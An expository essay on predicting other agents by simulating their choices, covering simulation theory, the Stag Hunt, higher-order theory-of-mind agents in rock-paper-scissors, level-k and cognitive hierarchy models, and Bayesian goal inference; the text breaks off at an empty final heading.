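# Predicting Other Agents by Simulating Their Choices: Methods, Failures and Use with AI Systems

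## Predicting an agent by putting oneself in its place

One way to predict what another agent will do is to work out what one would do in its place. To predict an opponent's next move, a chess player can imagine playing the other side, with the opponent's aim of winning and apparent beliefs about the position, and look for a good move. The player then predicts that the opponent will make that move. Philosophers call this method simulation. The agent making the prediction is the simulator, and the agent whose choice it predicts is the target.

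The idea has old roots, among other places in David Hume's and Adam Smith's writings on sympathy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) dates its modern form to 1986, when the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a paper defending it. Alvin Goldman followed in 1989 and did much to make it prominent. All three were writing about human psychology. They proposed that people understand one another by reusing their own minds, and opposed the widely held view that people rely on a tacit theory of how minds work. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simulation theory* (2000) also defines the idea by this reuse, in which a person imagines somebody else's thinking and decisions with the same resources they use for their own.

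Researchers disagree about whether people predict each other this way (Nichols, Stich and colleagues doubt that they do in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*), but one can study the method without settling that dispute. It requires only a way of making decisions and the ability to run it on someone else's inputs.

### A game for two hunters

Game theory provides a small test case. A game is a situation in which each player's payoff, meaning what that player receives, depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games* (Larrouy and Lecouteux, 2017) uses a game called the Stag Hunt. In the usual story, two hunters each choose what to hunt without seeing what the other is doing. Option A is to hunt a stag, which takes two people. Option B is to hunt hares, which one person can catch alone, though two hunters chasing the same hares each catch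 fewer.

| | Second hunter chooses A | Second hunter chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter chooses A** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **First hunter chooses B** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the first hunter's payoff in dollars, and the second number is the second hunter's.

Which option is better depends on what the other hunter chooses. If the other hunter chooses A, then A yields 3 and B yields 2. If the other hunter chooses B, then A yields nothing and B yields 1. Each hunter therefore needs a belief about the probability *p* that the other will choose A. The expected payoff of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by how likely each one is. This is 3*p* for A and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, for B. Option A has the higher expected payoff whenever *p* is greater than one half.

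An objective is what an agent is trying to achieve, written as a function that gives each outcome a value. The simplest objective in the Stag Hunt is to collect as many dollars as possible, in which case the value of an outcome is the hunter's own payoff. But a hunter could also care about what the other hunter gets, so we can't tell a hunter's objective from the payoff table alone. A decision procedure is the rule that turns options, beliefs and an objective into a choice. One such rule is "Take the option with the highest expected value".

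Larrouy and Lecouteux measure payoffs in dollars to avoid circular reasoning. Economists often derive a player's payoffs from the player's choices, so one would already have to know the choices before using those payoffs to predict them.

### Goldman's three steps

Suppose the first hunter wants to know what the second will do. Larrouy and Lecouteux apply three steps from Goldman's book *Simulating Minds* (2006) to this problem.

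First, the simulator adopts the beliefs and the objective that it supposes the target to have. The first hunter pretends to want the second hunter's payoff to be as large as possible, and pretends to believe that the first hunter will probably choose A. (Why the second hunter should believe this is a problem of its own, and here it is simply an assumption.)

Second, the simulator runs its own decision procedure on these borrowed inputs without acting on the result. Philosophers call this running the procedure "off-line". In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Frank is standing outside a café, wants a beer and believes he can buy one inside. His decision procedure returns "go in", and he goes in. Someone at home can imagine being there with Frank's desire and belief, and reach the same decision without acting on it. In the Stag Hunt, the first hunter compares 3 for A with 2 for B, given a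 partner who chooses A, and the procedure returns A.

Third, the simulator attributes the output to the target. The first hunter now believes that the second will choose A, and so chooses A as well.

Elsewhere, Goldman splits the last part into two steps. The simulator must recognise what kind of state the simulation has produced before judging that the target is in that state. Gordon objects that a simulator who has properly imagined being the target has no result to transfer to the target, because "I" already refers to the target within the imagination. The disagreement matters for a theory of how people acquire concepts of mental states, but it makes little difference to the forecast, since on both accounts the simulator predicts that the second hunter will choose A.

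The first step takes the most work, because the simulator can't observe the target's beliefs and objective directly. Simulation theorists suppose that a person begins without adjusting for any differences from the target. The 2009 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry gives the example of two people who have just heard a tornado siren. Neither has to imagine being in the other's position, because each is already in it. The simulator makes adjustments only after noticing a difference that seems relevant. In the 2017 version, someone wonders how an acquaintance will vote. Candidate *a* seems the obvious choice to the simulator, who then remembers things the acquaintance has said, along with oddities of dress and diet, tries to adopt the outlook behind them as an actor would for a part, and arrives at candidate *b*.

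Simulation can also supply some of the missing beliefs. Nichols and colleagues describe a man, Sven, who believes that all Italians like pasta and has just learnt that Maria is Italian. To predict what Sven will say about Maria and pasta, one can reason from his two beliefs and see what follows. This uses the simulator's capacity for inference, whereas the hunter example used its capacity for choice. The conclusion could then be an input to a second simulation, to predict what Sven will cook when Maria comes to dinner.

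### Four inputs, each of which can be wrong

One can write the whole prediction as a function:

predicted choice = *F*(*O*, *b*, *u*, *D*)

Here *O*, *b* and *u* are the set of options, the beliefs and the objective that the simulator attributes to the target, correctly or not, and *D* is a decision procedure. *F* means "run *D* on *O*, *b* and *u*". In a simulation, *D* is the simulator's own procedure. If all four match what is true of the target, and *D* always gives the same answer to the same inputs, the prediction must be correct. The first hunter's prediction was *F*({A, B}, "the other will choose A", "own dollars", "highest expected value") = A. Changing only one of the four can make this prediction false.

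The two hunters may have different options. For example, the second hunter may have broken its spear the night before and be unable to hunt stag. It then goes after hares because that is its only option, even though it would like to choose A, expects company, and reasons just as the first hunter does.

A mistake about beliefs has the same effect. If the second hunter believes there is a 0.4 chance that the first will choose A, its expected payoff is 1.2 from A and 1.4 from B, so it chooses B. Some errors don't change the prediction. A simulator that attributes a belief of 0.9 when the real figure is 0.6 still predicts correctly, because both are above one half. The closer the decision, the more accurately the simulator must know the target's beliefs.

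A simulator can get every payoff right and still be wrong about the other agent's objective. The second hunter might want to finish ahead of the first, and so value each outcome by its own dollars minus the other's. If the first hunter chooses A, the second finishes level by choosing A, with $3 each, and $2 ahead by choosing B. If the first chooses B, the second finishes $2 behind by choosing A and level by choosing B. The second hunter therefore chooses B whatever it expects the first to do.

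Finally, the target may use a different decision procedure. Larrouy and Lecouteux consider a target that follows the maximin rule, which means it picks the option whose worst possible result is best. The worst result is 0 for A and 1 for B, so this hunter also chooses B. It wants dollars, faces the payoffs in the table, and may even be fairly sure that the first hunter will choose A, but its rule doesn't use that belief. A simulator that maximises expected payoff could know everything about this target's situation, beliefs and wants, and still predict A.

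Nichols and colleagues list two sources of error, compared with the four listed here. Either the predictor's decision mechanism differs from the target's, or the mechanism has received the wrong pretend beliefs and desires. The longer list seems more useful in practice because the remedies differ. A simulator can correct a mistake about the target's beliefs by finding out what the target has seen, but that will not correct a mistake about what the target wants.

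In all four cases, an observer sees only that the simulator predicted A and the target chose B. Larrouy and Lecouteux suggest that simulators respond to such failures by revising the mental states they attributed and running the simulation again. With a maximin target, this can produce a correct prediction even though the simulator's account of the target is still false. Suppose the first hunter lowers the belief it attributes to the second hunter from 0.9 to 0.4, predicts B, and is right the next morning. It then promises the second hunter that it will hunt stag, reasonably concludes that the second hunter now expects A, predicts A, and is wrong again.

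### Simulation, theory and record

Gordon, Heal and Goldman opposed a view called theory-theory, which holds that a predictor derives forecasts from a stock of general principles about minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of such a principle is that if someone wants an outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, that person will decide to do it. Someone who knows that you want a newspaper, and that you believe the corner shop has one, can infer, without having to imagine wanting a newspaper, that you will decide to go to the shop.

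Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared theory-theory and simulation to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory, as in theory-theory, or test a model in a wind tunnel, as in simulation. Unlike the engineer, the simulator does not need to build a model, because it can use itself as the model.

The word "simulation" can mislead here because it also describes computer models. The hunter simulates another hunter without using equations about hunters, but the program forest managers use to simulate a fire contains equations for wind, moisture and tree density. Nichols and colleagues point out that the program predicts from a body of information about fires, and so belongs on the theory side.

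Record-based prediction needs even less, because it forecasts from what the target has done before, with no account of what the target believes or wants. If the second hunter has gone after stag on 18 of the last 20 mornings, one can predict stag for tomorrow and expect to be right about nine times in ten. The method is weak when circumstances change. Suppose the price of hares goes up, so that a lone hare hunter now gets 4 instead of 2. The record-based prediction is still stag. The simulator puts the new number in the table, finds that against a partner who hunts stag, hares are now worth 4 and stag only 3, and changes its prediction. But record-based prediction works very well for the maximin hunter, who has chosen hares every morning for reasons the simulator never understood.

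Daniel Dennett challenged the distinction between simulation and theory in 1987, arguing that simulation is theory in disguise. If I imagine being a suspension bridge in a high wind, he wrote, what I imagine happening depends on what I know about bridges, and he saw no reason why imagining being another person should be any different. Goldman replied that it depends on the target. People have to rely on their knowledge of bridges because nothing inside them works like a bridge. But their own decision-making works roughly like another person's, so they can run it and see what decision results.

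This seems right, but it makes the method depend on a resemblance that the simulator may not have checked. Frank Jackson argued in 1999 that relying on a simulation requires assuming that the target is similar to oneself, and that this assumption is itself a piece of theory. One reply in the literature is that a simulation can succeed because two agents are alike, whether or not the simulator has any view on the matter, just as salt dissolves because of its molecular structure, whether or not anyone knows the chemistry. This explains how simulations can be correct, but it doesn't give the simulator a reason to trust one beforehand, which is the more pressing need for somebody about to go after a stag alone.

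Heal herself limited simulation to the steps that connect beliefs, desires and decisions by way of reasons, such as the step from wanting sushi, and believing that a certain restaurant delivers it, to calling the restaurant. If you have taken a drug and I want to know what state of mind it will put you in, I need information about the drug, because reasoning from your point of view won't tell me. Many writers now accept some mixture of the two methods. The encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory* describes a predictor that first simulates what it would do itself, then corrects the answer for known differences between itself and the target.

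Despite these problems, simulation has the advantage of reusing the decision procedure an agent already has. An agent that predicts from a theory also needs a separate model of decision making, written out as principles, and such principles get long. The Stanford Encyclopedia's 2009 version tries to write one for predicting what a person will do after losing a credit card. The principle has to mention the bad consequence the person foresees, the action that would prevent it, the person's wish to avoid it, and the absence of any belief that the action would bring on something worse, and it still includes an "etc." When people are asked what they would do if their own card went missing, most just imagine that it has and answer.

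Simulation saves work only in the step from beliefs and an objective to a choice. The simulator still has to find out what the target believes and wants, just as the theorist does. It also has to keep its own beliefs and wants out of the calculation, which takes effort, and simulation theorists expect people to fail at this fairly often. When they fail, they predict what they would do in the target's situation with their own beliefs and wants.

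## Making the prediction and choosing how deeply to reason

In the Stag Hunt, the first hunter assumed that the second hunter expected it to choose A. When agents meet repeatedly, the simulator can replace this assumption with an inference. The target has seen the simulator's past choices, so the simulator can use them to work out what the target probably expects from it. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, turned this idea into an algorithm and had computer agents use it against each other in four games.

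The main example is rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. A player who picks at random has an expected payoff of zero whatever the opponent does, but can't exploit the opponent's habits. In programming competitions for the game, random programs finish with average scores. The program that won in 2000 looked for patterns in its opponent's play and allowed for the opponent doing the same.

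### One round of rock-paper-scissors

The simplest agent in the study makes only record-based predictions. Suppose the target's past moves lead the agent to expect rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so playing paper is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rock is worth −0.1 and scissors −0.2, so the agent plays paper. De Weerd and colleagues call this a zero-order agent because it attributes no beliefs or objective to the target.

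A first-order agent keeps the same record and adds a second set of probabilities for how it thinks the target expects it to play. In the example, these are 0.4 for rock, 0.5 for paper and 0.1 for scissors. The agent runs its own decision function on these attributed beliefs, using the target's payoffs, which is the off-line step from the previous section. Paper has the highest expected payoff for the target, at 0.3, so the agent predicts paper.

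The record pointed to rock and the simulation to paper, so the agent has two conflicting forecasts. It combines them using *c*, a number between 0 and 1 that represents its confidence in first-order reasoning. It multiplies every record-based probability by (1 − *c*), then adds *c* to the probability of the option that the simulation predicted. With a confidence of 0.9, the probability of paper rises from 0.3 to 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 = 0.93. The agent then chooses scissors, the best response to the blended beliefs.

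| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-based belief about the target's move | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Belief attributed to the target about the simulator's move | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Value of each option to the target, given that belief | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Blended belief about the target's move | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Value of each option to the simulator | −0.91 | 0.03 | 0.88 |

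With these numbers, the simulation changes the choice from paper to scissors whenever the confidence is above one third.

The simulation returns one option rather than a probability for each. De Weerd and colleagues chose this because the agent can easily check a single prediction against what the target then does. But the agent puts the full weight of 0.9 on paper even when paper scores only slightly higher than the next option in the simulation. If the target values two options almost equally, a small error in the simulator's estimate of those values can make the prediction wrong.

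### Adjusting the confidence

After each round the agent updates its confidence, *c*, at a rate set by its learning speed, λ. A correct prediction changes *c* to (1 − λ)*c* + λ, and a wrong one changes it to (1 − λ)*c*. With a learning speed of 0.6, a confidence of 0.9 rises to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.96 if the target plays paper, and falls to 0.36 if it doesn't. Agents start with a confidence of zero against an unfamiliar opponent, so they rely on the record at first and turn to simulation only after simulation has made some correct predictions.

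The same rule updates the beliefs. If the target has played paper, the record-based probabilities become 0.2 for rock, 0.72 for paper and 0.08 for scissors. The attributed beliefs concern the simulator's own moves, so the simulator updates them with its own last move, scissors, and they become 0.16 for rock, 0.20 for paper and 0.64 for scissors. (The paper's worked example swaps the figures for rock and paper here, which doesn't affect the next choice.) A target that expects scissors should play rock, so the simulator predicts rock and plays paper. A zero-order agent would have expected the target to repeat paper, played scissors, and lost to the target's rock.

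Suppose instead that the target had played scissors in the first round, contrary to the prediction. The record becomes 0.2, 0.12 and 0.68, and the confidence drops to 0.36. The simulation still predicts rock for the next round, since the simulator's own last move is the same as before. But the blended beliefs are now about 0.49 for rock, 0.08 for paper and 0.44 for scissors, and the best response to them is rock, as it is to the record alone. If the confidence had stayed at 0.9, the agent would have acted on the simulation and played paper, so this one failure was enough to change its move.

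The confidence tells the agent whether its predictions have been working, but not which input was wrong when they fail. (Diagnosing a faulty model is a separate problem, which comes up later.)

### Reasoning about a target that also simulates

A first-order agent treats its target as a zero-order agent, one that looks only at the record. This is a mistake if the target is also putting itself in the first-order agent's place. A second-order agent accounts for this by simulating its target as a first-order agent.

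The simulator needs a third set of probabilities for this, representing what it supposes the target thinks the simulator expects the target to do. In the paper's example these are 0.3 for rock, 0.3 for paper and 0.4 for scissors. The best response to them is rock, so the simulator concludes that the target will predict that the simulator plays rock. It then blends this prediction into the beliefs it attributed to the target (0.4, 0.5 and 0.1), just as the target would if it were a first-order agent. The simulator doesn't know how confident the target is in its own simulations, so it uses a fixed value of 0.8. In this model, the target expects rock with probability 0.88, and its best response is paper.

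The second-order agent now has three forecasts: rock from the record, and paper from both first-order and second-order reasoning. It blends the first-order prediction into the record as before, then blends in the second-order prediction using a separate confidence (0.1 in the example). The resulting probabilities are 0.045 for rock, 0.937 for paper and 0.018 for scissors, so the agent again plays scissors.

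When the target does play paper, both simulations were right, but the agent raises only its first-order confidence. It raises its confidence in a higher order only when that order was right and every lower order was wrong. This makes the agent less likely to overestimate the target's sophistication.

A third-order agent simulates a second-order agent, and so on. Each further order needs one more set of beliefs and doubles the number of times the agent runs its decision function, starting from 1 at zero order. The number doubles because a third-order agent, for example, does everything a second-order agent does and then does it all again from the target's side. Storing intermediate results reduces the number of runs from 8 to 7 at third order and from 16 to 11 at fourth. The runs take little computation in rock-paper-scissors, but in a game with several rounds each run means planning ahead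 to the end of the game.

### What the simulator copies from itself

The algorithm fills several gaps in the simulator's knowledge of the target by assuming that the two are alike. It assumes that the target, like the simulator, chooses the option with the highest expected payoff and learns from past moves by the same rule and at the same speed. The agents never try to estimate an opponent's learning speed.

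A wrong learning speed can spoil a prediction even when the simulator has everything else right. In the example, the simulator has just played scissors and updates the target's supposed beliefs with a learning speed of 0.6, which leads it to predict rock. Suppose the target did start from beliefs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, but its learning speed is only 0.1, so its beliefs become 0.36, 0.45 and 0.19. It still thinks paper is the simulator's most likely move, but its best option is again paper. The simulator, expecting rock, also plays paper and draws a round it could have won with scissors.

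This error made little difference in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where De Weerd and colleagues found no improvement when the two learning speeds happened to match. But in their two more complicated games, first-order agents scored better when their opponents learned at the same speed as they did. The fixed confidence of 0.8 seems harmless, because any value above 0.5 gave results that looked the same.

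Every agent wants to win and the payoffs are known, so the target's objective is the only input the simulator doesn't have to guess. The results below therefore show how much depth helps when the simulator has the objective right.

### Four games

The researchers paired each agent with an opponent one order below it and tried learning speeds from 0 to 1 for both players. They also used three games other than rock-paper-scissors, each to check something about the result.

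Rock-paper-scissors has only three options, so there can be at most three different predictions about the next move, and deeper reasoning may just repeat earlier ones. "Elemental" rock-paper-scissors raises this limit to five options, each of which beats one other and loses to one other. Rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock also has five, but each beats two others, so an agent that expects paper can respond equally well with scissors or lizard. This makes opponents harder to predict. In Limited Bidding, each player has five tokens numbered 1 to 5 and bids one in each of five rounds. The higher token wins the round, and no token can be used twice, so players have to plan ahead.

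| Game | First order against zero order | Second order against first | Third order against second | Fourth order against third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | Wins on average if its learning speed is above 0.1 | Wins, by slightly less | Wins narrowly, and can lose to a slow learner | The faster learner wins |
| Elemental version | Wins, by slightly less than in the ordinary game | Wins, by slightly less than in the ordinary game | Wins narrowly | The faster learner wins |
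| Lizard-Spock version | Wins in most cases, by less | Wins on average if its learning speed is above 0.7, and can lose if it learns slowly | Does well against slow learners and poorly against fast ones | Mostly the faster learner wins |
| Limited Bidding | Wins on average if its learning speed is above 0.08 | Wins on average if its learning speed is above 0.12 | Barely wins | No advantage |

The first two orders of simulation help in all four games, but higher orders add little. Adding options didn't change this, so the fact that rock-paper-scissors has only three can't explain the small gains.

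The paper's explanation is that a second-order opponent becomes erratic when it meets a third-order agent. Both agents start by playing from the record. Each notices that its first-order predictions are correct, gains confidence in them, and starts to act like a first-order agent. First-order predictions then fail and second-order predictions succeed, so both agents move up again. The second-order opponent can't represent an agent that reasons as deeply as itself, so all its predictions now fail. It loses confidence in every order and goes back to playing from the record. The third-order agent responds by dropping down to first-order play. The opponent can recognise this, so its confidence in second-order reasoning recovers and the process repeats. The third-order agent has a correct model of how its opponent reasons at each stage, but the opponent keeps moving between stages.

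This explanation depends on how these agents adjust their confidence, and a different rule might give a different limit. The setting also favours simulation because each agent faces an opponent of a kind that its model includes, which is the best case for any model. Even so, in further experiments with simple games like rock-paper-scissors, an agent seemed to gain more from a better memory of its opponent's past moves than from attributing beliefs to the opponent. In Limited Bidding, simulation gave an advantage that memory didn't.

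An opponent can also defend itself without reasoning more deeply. The simulations work because agents always take the option with the highest expected payoff, even when it is only slightly better than the next. De Weerd and colleagues suggest that an agent would be harder to exploit if it chose options with probabilities proportional to their expected payoffs, but it would then sometimes pass up its best move.

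### Other ways to stop the regress

Any agent that models agents who model it has to stop reasoning at some depth. Classical game theory often sets no limit and assumes that the players are rational, know that they are all rational, know that they know it, and so on without end. In these four games, that assumption leads to random play.

Limited Bidding with three tokens shows why. After an opening round with a winner, each player has two tokens left and can do no better than choose between them at random. Both players can work this out in advance and calculate what each opening bid is worth. Token 2 does well against 1, 3 against 2, and 1 against 3. Bidding 1 works against 3 because the opponent has used its best token on a round that token 2 would also have won. The opening bid is therefore like rock-paper-scissors, and the solution is to bid at random. Both players then have an expected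 score of zero, so an agent that reasons to unlimited depth gives up the gains that a first-order agent makes against a predictable opponent.

The main alternatives limit the depth of reasoning. They differ in how they model the lowest-level agent and in what an agent at one level believes about the agents below it.

Level-*k* models, which economists developed in the 1990s, start with a level-0 player who doesn't reason about others and, in many applications, picks at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. In a standard example, many players each name a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random choices average 50, so a level-1 player names about 33, a level-2 player about 22 and a level-3 player about 15. If everyone reasoned to unlimited depth, they would all name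 0.

In the 2004 cognitive hierarchy model of Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong, a player believes that the others are spread over all the lower levels in proportions that follow a Poisson distribution, rather than all being exactly one level below the player. If the mean of that distribution is 1.5, a level-2 player thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. The player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and names about 27. A level-3 player names about 24. Extra depth changes the answer less than in a level-*k* model, because even a deep reasoner expects many of the others to be shallow.

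In their standard forms, both models take the target's objective from the payoff table and assume that each player wants to maximize its own payoff. They need little computation, since each further level adds only one best response for each type of player. Neither model needs a record of the target's past choices, so an agent can use them the first time it meets someone, when de Weerd's agents have only random starting beliefs. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of this research, argues that such models matter in these first encounters. With enough experience of similar games, people tend to learn to play an equilibrium, a state in which each player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. Without that experience, they would have to reach equilibrium by reasoning, and in many games the reasoning required is too complex to be plausible.

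The prediction depends heavily on how the level-0 player chooses, though. If level 0 picks at random in rock-paper-scissors, all three options are worth zero to level 1, so the model makes no prediction. The same happens in the Stag Hunt from the previous section, where A and B are worth the same against a partner who chooses A half the time. De Weerd's algorithm avoids this by basing level 0 on the target's past choices instead of random choice.

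Interactive POMDPs, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005, are more general and require much more computation. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) models an agent that makes a series of decisions without seeing everything about its situation. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and updates these probabilities as it makes observations. In the interactive version, the agent also assigns probabilities to candidate models of the other agent. Each candidate can specify the other agent's beliefs, what it can observe, and its objective. These beliefs may in turn be about models of the first agent, and so on down to a fixed level at which the modeled agents don't reason about other agents.

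This is the only method here that tries to infer the target's objective. It can consider only the objectives among its candidates, though, and the number of candidates multiplies with each level of reasoning. If an agent considers ten models of the target, each of which considers ten models of the agent, and so on for three levels, it has roughly a thousand planning problems to solve, and even one can be hard.

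| Method | At the bottom | Assumed objective of the target | Cost of more depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Weerd and colleagues | The target's past moves | Winning, with known payoffs | Doubles with each order, or less if the agent stores results |
| Level-*k* | A player who does not reason about others, often a random one | Its own payoff in the table | One best response per level |
| Cognitive hierarchy | The same | Its own payoff in the table | One best response per level |
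| Interactive POMDP | A model that does not reason about others | Uncertain, from a list of candidates | Multiplies by the number of candidates at each level |

### How deeply people reason

Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang tested second-order reasoning in 2002 with a game that moves through four cells, A to D. Each cell contains a payoff for each player. Player 1 decides whether to stop at A or go on to B, Player 2 then decides whether to stop at B or go on to C, and Player 1 decides whether to stop at C or go on to D, where the game ends. The players receive whatever is in the cell where the game stops. These payoffs illustrate the problem:

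| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **Player 2** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Player 1 would like the game to stop at B. If Player 1 expects Player 2 to simply go after the 4 in cell C, stopping at A for 3 seems better than moving to B and ending up at D with 2. But Player 2 can see that Player 1 would move from C to D, leaving Player 2 with 2 instead of 4, so Player 2 should stop at B and take 3. If Player 1 realises this, they will move to B and get 4.

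According to *Reasoning about self and others* (Meijering, 2014), Hedden and Zhang's adult participants at first didn't seem to realise that the other player was reasoning about them. Several later studies also found that adults and children struggle with such games, and most concluded that people lack the ability or mental capacity for second-order reasoning. Meijering doubted this, because children can follow stories in which one character has beliefs about another's beliefs. He suspected that players could form the second-order belief but failed to use it when choosing a move.

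He tested this on 93 psychology students by helping some of them connect the two. One group practised on games with one decision, then two, then three, while another got Hedden and Zhang's original practice games, which all had three decisions but didn't require second-order reasoning. Half the students had to predict Player 2's move before making their own. Some also saw a more concrete display that made the order of the decisions clearer. Students did better with the kinds of help that targeted this connection.

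A press report (Medical Xpress, 2010) describes another experiment with a similar result. Students moved around a set of numbered spaces with an unseen opponent, actually a computer, and the two took turns deciding whether to stop. The students were more likely to win money on high numbers, and the opponent on low ones. The students adopted second-order reasoning "easily and consistently", contrary to earlier findings. This may be partly because it is unusually easy to imagine being an opponent who wants the exact opposite of what you want.

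People may be able to reason more deeply than they do in a particular game. In *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) note that researchers usually attribute shallow play to limited ability, and propose a way to test that assumption. Players may also stop early because of what they expect others to do. In the number contest, someone who expects others to name 33 should name 22, even if they could easily calculate further.

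People may also appear to be simulating others when they aren't. *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* (Verbrugge, de Weerd and Diepgrond, 2018) compared people's choices in matching pennies with those of artificial agents. Each player in this game shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they don't. Many children and adults appeared to attribute beliefs to their opponents, but the method also often classed participants as following a simpler rule that reacted only to the previous round. The paper suggests that people may not rely mainly on reasoning about minds when they compete.

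The highest estimate comes from a cooperative game. Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008), in *Game Theory of Mind*, had six people play a version of the Stag Hunt in a grid maze, with a computer as the other hunter. A rabbit was worth 10 points to whoever caught it. The stag was worth 20 points to each hunter, but it could escape unless both closed in on it. Players lost a point each turn, so chasing the stag with a partner who was after rabbits wasted points. Of the two computer partners, one went for rabbits unless both hunters were already close to the stag, while the other pursued the stag even when a rabbit was nearby.

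In Yoshida and colleagues' model, a first-order player ignores the other's goals, a second-order player assumes that the other is first-order, and so on. This numbering starts at one, so it runs roughly one ahead of de Weerd's. The best reply to a player of order *k* is to play at order *k* + 1, which leads back to the regress. The researchers stop it by limiting how sophisticated each player thinks its partner could be. Within that limit, the player infers its partner's order from the partner's moves. In one simulated game, this took about sixty moves because the paths to the stag and the rabbit began in the same direction.

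A limit of five best fitted the six people's choices. Yoshida and colleagues contrast this with estimates of about 1.5 to 2 steps from cognitive hierarchy models, and suggest that the one-shot games behind those estimates give people less reason to model an opponent carefully. They also warn that the two scales don't measure the same thing. The figure of five also seems unreliable because the computer partners never played above order five, so the subjects had no use for a higher limit. In addition, strategies from the fourth order upwards were nearly identical in a simpler version of the game, which makes it hard to tell from someone's moves which one they are using. I am more comfortable reading the result as evidence that the subjects adapted to their partner than as a measurement of how many levels they used.

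The game also shows how hard it can be to separate a player's depth of reasoning from its objective. In the model, low-order players end up hunting rabbits and high-order players cooperate on the stag. But Yoshida and colleagues show that players who don't represent each other's goals at all can settle into the same cooperation if they value the other's payoff as well as their own. A hunter who goes after the stag may therefore be selfish and reasoning several levels deep, or may just want its partner to do well. The two behave differently only before play settles, when a selfish, sophisticated hunter adjusts its strategy to its partner and an altruist keeps to the same one. The six subjects did adjust, so the researchers concluded that they were modelling their partners.

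## Working out what the other agent wants from what it does

Most of the methods in the previous section take the target's objective from the payoff table. A simulator that doesn't know the objective can try to infer it by running its simulation in reverse. It starts from the target's observed choice and looks for the objective that would have led the simulator itself to make that choice.

### From actions to goals

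To do this, the simulator needs a list of goals the target might have, and a probability for each before it sees any evidence. It also needs a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given situation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives:

P(*g* | *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) ∝ P(*g*) × π(*a*₁ | *s*₁, *g*) × … × π(*a*ₙ | *s*ₙ, *g*)

Here *g* is a candidate goal and *a*₁ is the target's first action, taken in situation *s*₁. The term π(*a* | *s*, *g*) is the probability that the simulator would itself take action *a* in situation *s* if it had goal *g*. The sign ∝ means that one calculates the right-hand side for every candidate goal, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

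Suppose a target comes to a fork three times and goes left, left, then right. The simulator would go left with probability 0.8 if it had goal A and 0.3 if it had goal B, and it initially considers the target equally likely to have either goal. Multiplying that initial probability by the probability of each choice gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.064 for A and 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.0315 for B. The probability that the target has goal A is therefore 0.064 / (0.064 + 0.0315), or about 0.67, down from 0.88 before the right turn.

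The policy has to allow for mistakes. If the simulator assumed the target always takes its best option, a single slip would reduce the probability of the true goal to zero. A common solution is to make each action's probability proportional to exp(β × value), where value means how well the action serves the goal. Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality. A high β describes an agent that nearly always picks the best option, and a β of zero describes one that picks at random. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the same rule with costs in place of values, which puts a minus sign in front of β.

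In the Stag Hunt, the first hunter can use this rule to help work out whether the second wants dollars or wants to finish ahead. Suppose the second hunter is 90% sure that the first will hunt stag. If it wants dollars, stag is worth 2.7 to it and hares 1.9, so with a β of 1 it hunts stag with probability 0.69. If it wants to finish ahead, stag is worth −0.2 and hares 1.8, and the probability falls to 0.12. If the first hunter initially considers both objectives equally likely, seeing the second hunt stag once raises the probability that it wants dollars to 0.85. With a β of 0.1, the same observation raises it only to 0.54, because the second hunter's choices are then close to random and depend little on what it wants.

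A choice of hares is harder to interpret, because it also depends on the second hunter's beliefs. A hunter that wants to finish ahead is 2.8 times as likely to choose hares as one that wants dollars and is 90% sure of company. If the hunter that wants dollars is only 40% sure of company, the ratio falls to 1.6. A simulator that is unsure of the target's beliefs should therefore infer beliefs and goal together. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* does this by assigning a probability to each combination of beliefs and goal and allowing for every state of the world the target may have been in.

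A more serious problem is that the true goal may not be on the list. The probabilities of the candidates always add up to 1, so the formula can't return "neither". Suppose the target at the fork has a third goal, C, which makes it go left 60% of the time. After 100 moves, 60 of them to the left, the odds in favour of A over B are more than 6,000 to 1. The simulator is then almost certain of A, but only because B fits the moves even worse than A does. An agent with goal A would go left about 80 times, and would do so 60 times or fewer in less than one run in 100,000.

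More evidence makes this error worse. In the long run, any target that goes left more than about 56% of the time will convince the simulator that it has goal A, and any target that does so less often will convince it of B. The simulator could notice the problem by checking how well A predicts the moves instead of only comparing it with B. (What to do then, including how to add goals to the list, comes later.)

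### Self Other-Modeling

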